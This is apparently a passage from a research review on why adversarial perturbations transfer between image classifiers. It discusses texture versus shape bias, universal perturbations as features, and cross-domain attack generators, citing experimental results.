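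On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples transferred well among three supervised architectures but badly between supervised and contrastive networks, even when the architecture was the same. The attack's loss explains some of this difference. In one test, classification accuracy was 78.5% without an attack. Attacking the full contrastive objective lowered it only to 70.3%, while pushing the clean and altered images' features apart lowered it to 33.2%, and attacking the classification loss directly lowered it to 0.8%.

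Nakka and Salzmann's generator also works by pushing features apart, which may be why feature attacks can cross this barrier. The dSVA generator, whose surrogates learned without labels, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on most images, but its perturbation budget was 10, compared with 4 in Li and colleagues' tests of attack objectives.

Because these faint patterns are only weakly useful across training methods, how a network learned may matter more for transfer between tasks than what it outputs. Many detectors and segmentation networks learn from labels and start from ImageNet classifiers, so they may well use the same patterns as a classifier. An attack that alters those patterns should have less effect on a network that learned to fill in or denoise images. Li and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they scored every network on classification.

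They also question whether the data can explain all the vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on robust features alone produces a fairly robust network. When Li and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, accuracy fell from about 82% to 12% at ε = 4. Either the procedure failed to remove all the fragile patterns or the network acquired weaknesses that weren't in the data.

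### Is texture the shared weakness?

A more concrete candidate for a common weakness is reliance on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They compared how people and four convolutional networks classified them. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

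If photograph classifiers depend on texture, a generator that adds texture could fool many of them at once. The same experiments suggest that this dependence comes largely from the data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape 81% of the time. They also tested a version of the network limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches. The correct class was among its top five answers for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 10% of the repainted ones. Local texture is therefore strongly predictive in ImageNet, and networks should exploit such patterns if the data account is right.

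The connection between texture and adversarial attacks is less direct. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that adding repainted images to the training data made a ResNet-50 somewhat harder to attack, and that adversarially trained networks are less sensitive to texture. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also finds that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape, but the hidden units in those networks had no strong preference for shape or texture and responded instead to simple, low-level patterns. Researchers could test whether texture causes transfer by applying the same transferred attack to two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary ImageNet and the other on the repainted version.

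Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the texture bias itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the mixed pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the texture often includes pieces of shape. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They removed local shape by cutting each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, and removed texture by smoothing the picture while preserving its edges.

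| Viewer | Accuracy kept without local shape | Accuracy kept without texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% |
| ViT (transformer) | 64% | 92% |
| Swin (transformer) | 71% | 91% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 76% | 95% |

By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 depends far more on local shape than on texture. But the two treatments weren't equally severe. In Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, at nearly the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. The comparison between networks is more reliable, because every network was tested on the same altered pictures. Transformers, CLIP and a ResNet-50 with modern training all lost less accuracy than the basic ResNet-50 in both tests, so architecture alone doesn't explain the difference.

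Burgert and colleagues also compared domains, using the same architecture throughout. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on shape, while those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Networks trained on medical images often depended on colour, except those trained on chest X-rays, which have no colour. If attacks work by disturbing the information a network relies on, these differences should limit transfer between domains. The study didn't include any attacks, so this remains a prediction.

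A NeurIPS reviewer of *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* noticed the label "jigsaw puzzle" among the examples and asked whether features in the paintings were biased towards it. The label could be a sign of added texture. A jigsaw has the same interlocking outline all over its surface, so a generator that covers photographs with a repeated pattern might push them towards that class. But the reviewer was commenting on the few examples shown, which are weak evidence of how often this happens. Counting the labels that ImageNet networks give to images altered by the ChexNet generators would be more informative. If most of the errors fell into a few classes with strong textures, the attack probably works by adding a texture those networks recognise, and needn't exploit anything specific to X-rays.

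### Universal perturbations as features

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue that a universal perturbation is a feature and that the image beneath it acts as noise. They ran VGG-19 separately on an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and recorded the logits for all 1,000 classes. They then measured how strongly the logits for the sum correlated with those for the image and those for the perturbation.

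To check the method, they added pairs of ordinary photographs together. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases it was the photograph whose logits correlated more with the sum's. When they added a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" to a photograph, the logits for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the photograph. When they instead used a perturbation made for that one image, the photograph influenced the logits more than the perturbation did, although the network still misclassified the image.

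If the pictures are only noise, the attacker's choice of pictures shouldn't matter much. Zhang and colleagues built targeted universal perturbations at ε = 10 from four sets of photographs, using eight target classes. Average targeted success against GoogLeNet was 59.9% with ImageNet, 59.8% with COCO, 58.9% with VOC and 60.0% with Places365. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the attacker does need some variety in the background.

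This is the image-shift setting again, because every network they attacked was trained on ImageNet. The information about the target class comes from the surrogate, not from the attacker's images.

The transfer results are harder to explain with the data account. The table shows how the "sea lion" perturbations, built with COCO photographs, performed on other ImageNet networks.

| Surrogate | Target | Any error | Labelled "sea lion" |
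|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 93.6% | 82.9% |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 83.0% | 13.7% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 83.4% | 44.5% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 36.7% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 55.1% | 1.6% |
| GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | 34.9% | 0.3% |

All these networks were trained on the same photographs of sea lions. If the perturbation consisted of patterns that predict sea lions in ImageNet, the other networks should often have predicted "sea lion" too. Outside the VGG family they almost never did, although the perturbation still caused many errors. A single regular wave made without a surrogate causes errors at similar rates, so much of the untargeted transfer may come from a general sensitivity to strong patterns.

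Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, measured how much predictive information universal perturbations contain. They repeated Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment on ten broad ImageNet classes, using random labels. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples labelled 74.5% of unaltered test images correctly. Accuracy was 23.2% when the examples were made with universal perturbations, against 10% for chance. Accuracy fell as each perturbation had to work on more images, to 57.1% for two images, 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256.

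Some of this drop may come from repetition, since a network can learn to recognise a few fixed patterns without learning anything about real birds or dogs. But the transfer test supports the same conclusion. For every class, universal perturbations produced the chosen label less often than ordinary ones did on both a second ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. Park and colleagues counted only images that had fooled the surrogate, so a weaker attack on the surrogate doesn't explain the difference.

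Universal perturbations nevertheless look more meaningful to people. When magnified, they show shapes like birds' heads or the outlines of cars, and the patches that look most like the chosen class fool the network most often. Universal perturbations still have some effect when shifted in any direction, while ordinary perturbations do no better than chance when shifted by more than eight pixels.

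The two papers use "feature" in different senses. Zhang and colleagues mean a pattern that a network responds to strongly, whereas Park and colleagues mean a pattern that helps classify unaltered images. A pattern can dominate one network's output without predicting much about real images. There is some overlap between the two senses, however. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes work by Jetley and colleagues showing that the same directions make a network both accurate and vulnerable.

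This distinction matters for attacks between domains, because generators trained with BIA or with Nakka and Salzmann's method behave much like universal perturbations. The strongest evidence that transferable perturbations reflect the data comes from perturbations made for one image at a time, so it may not apply to these generators. Repeating the relabelling experiment with a generator's outputs would show how much predictive information they contain.
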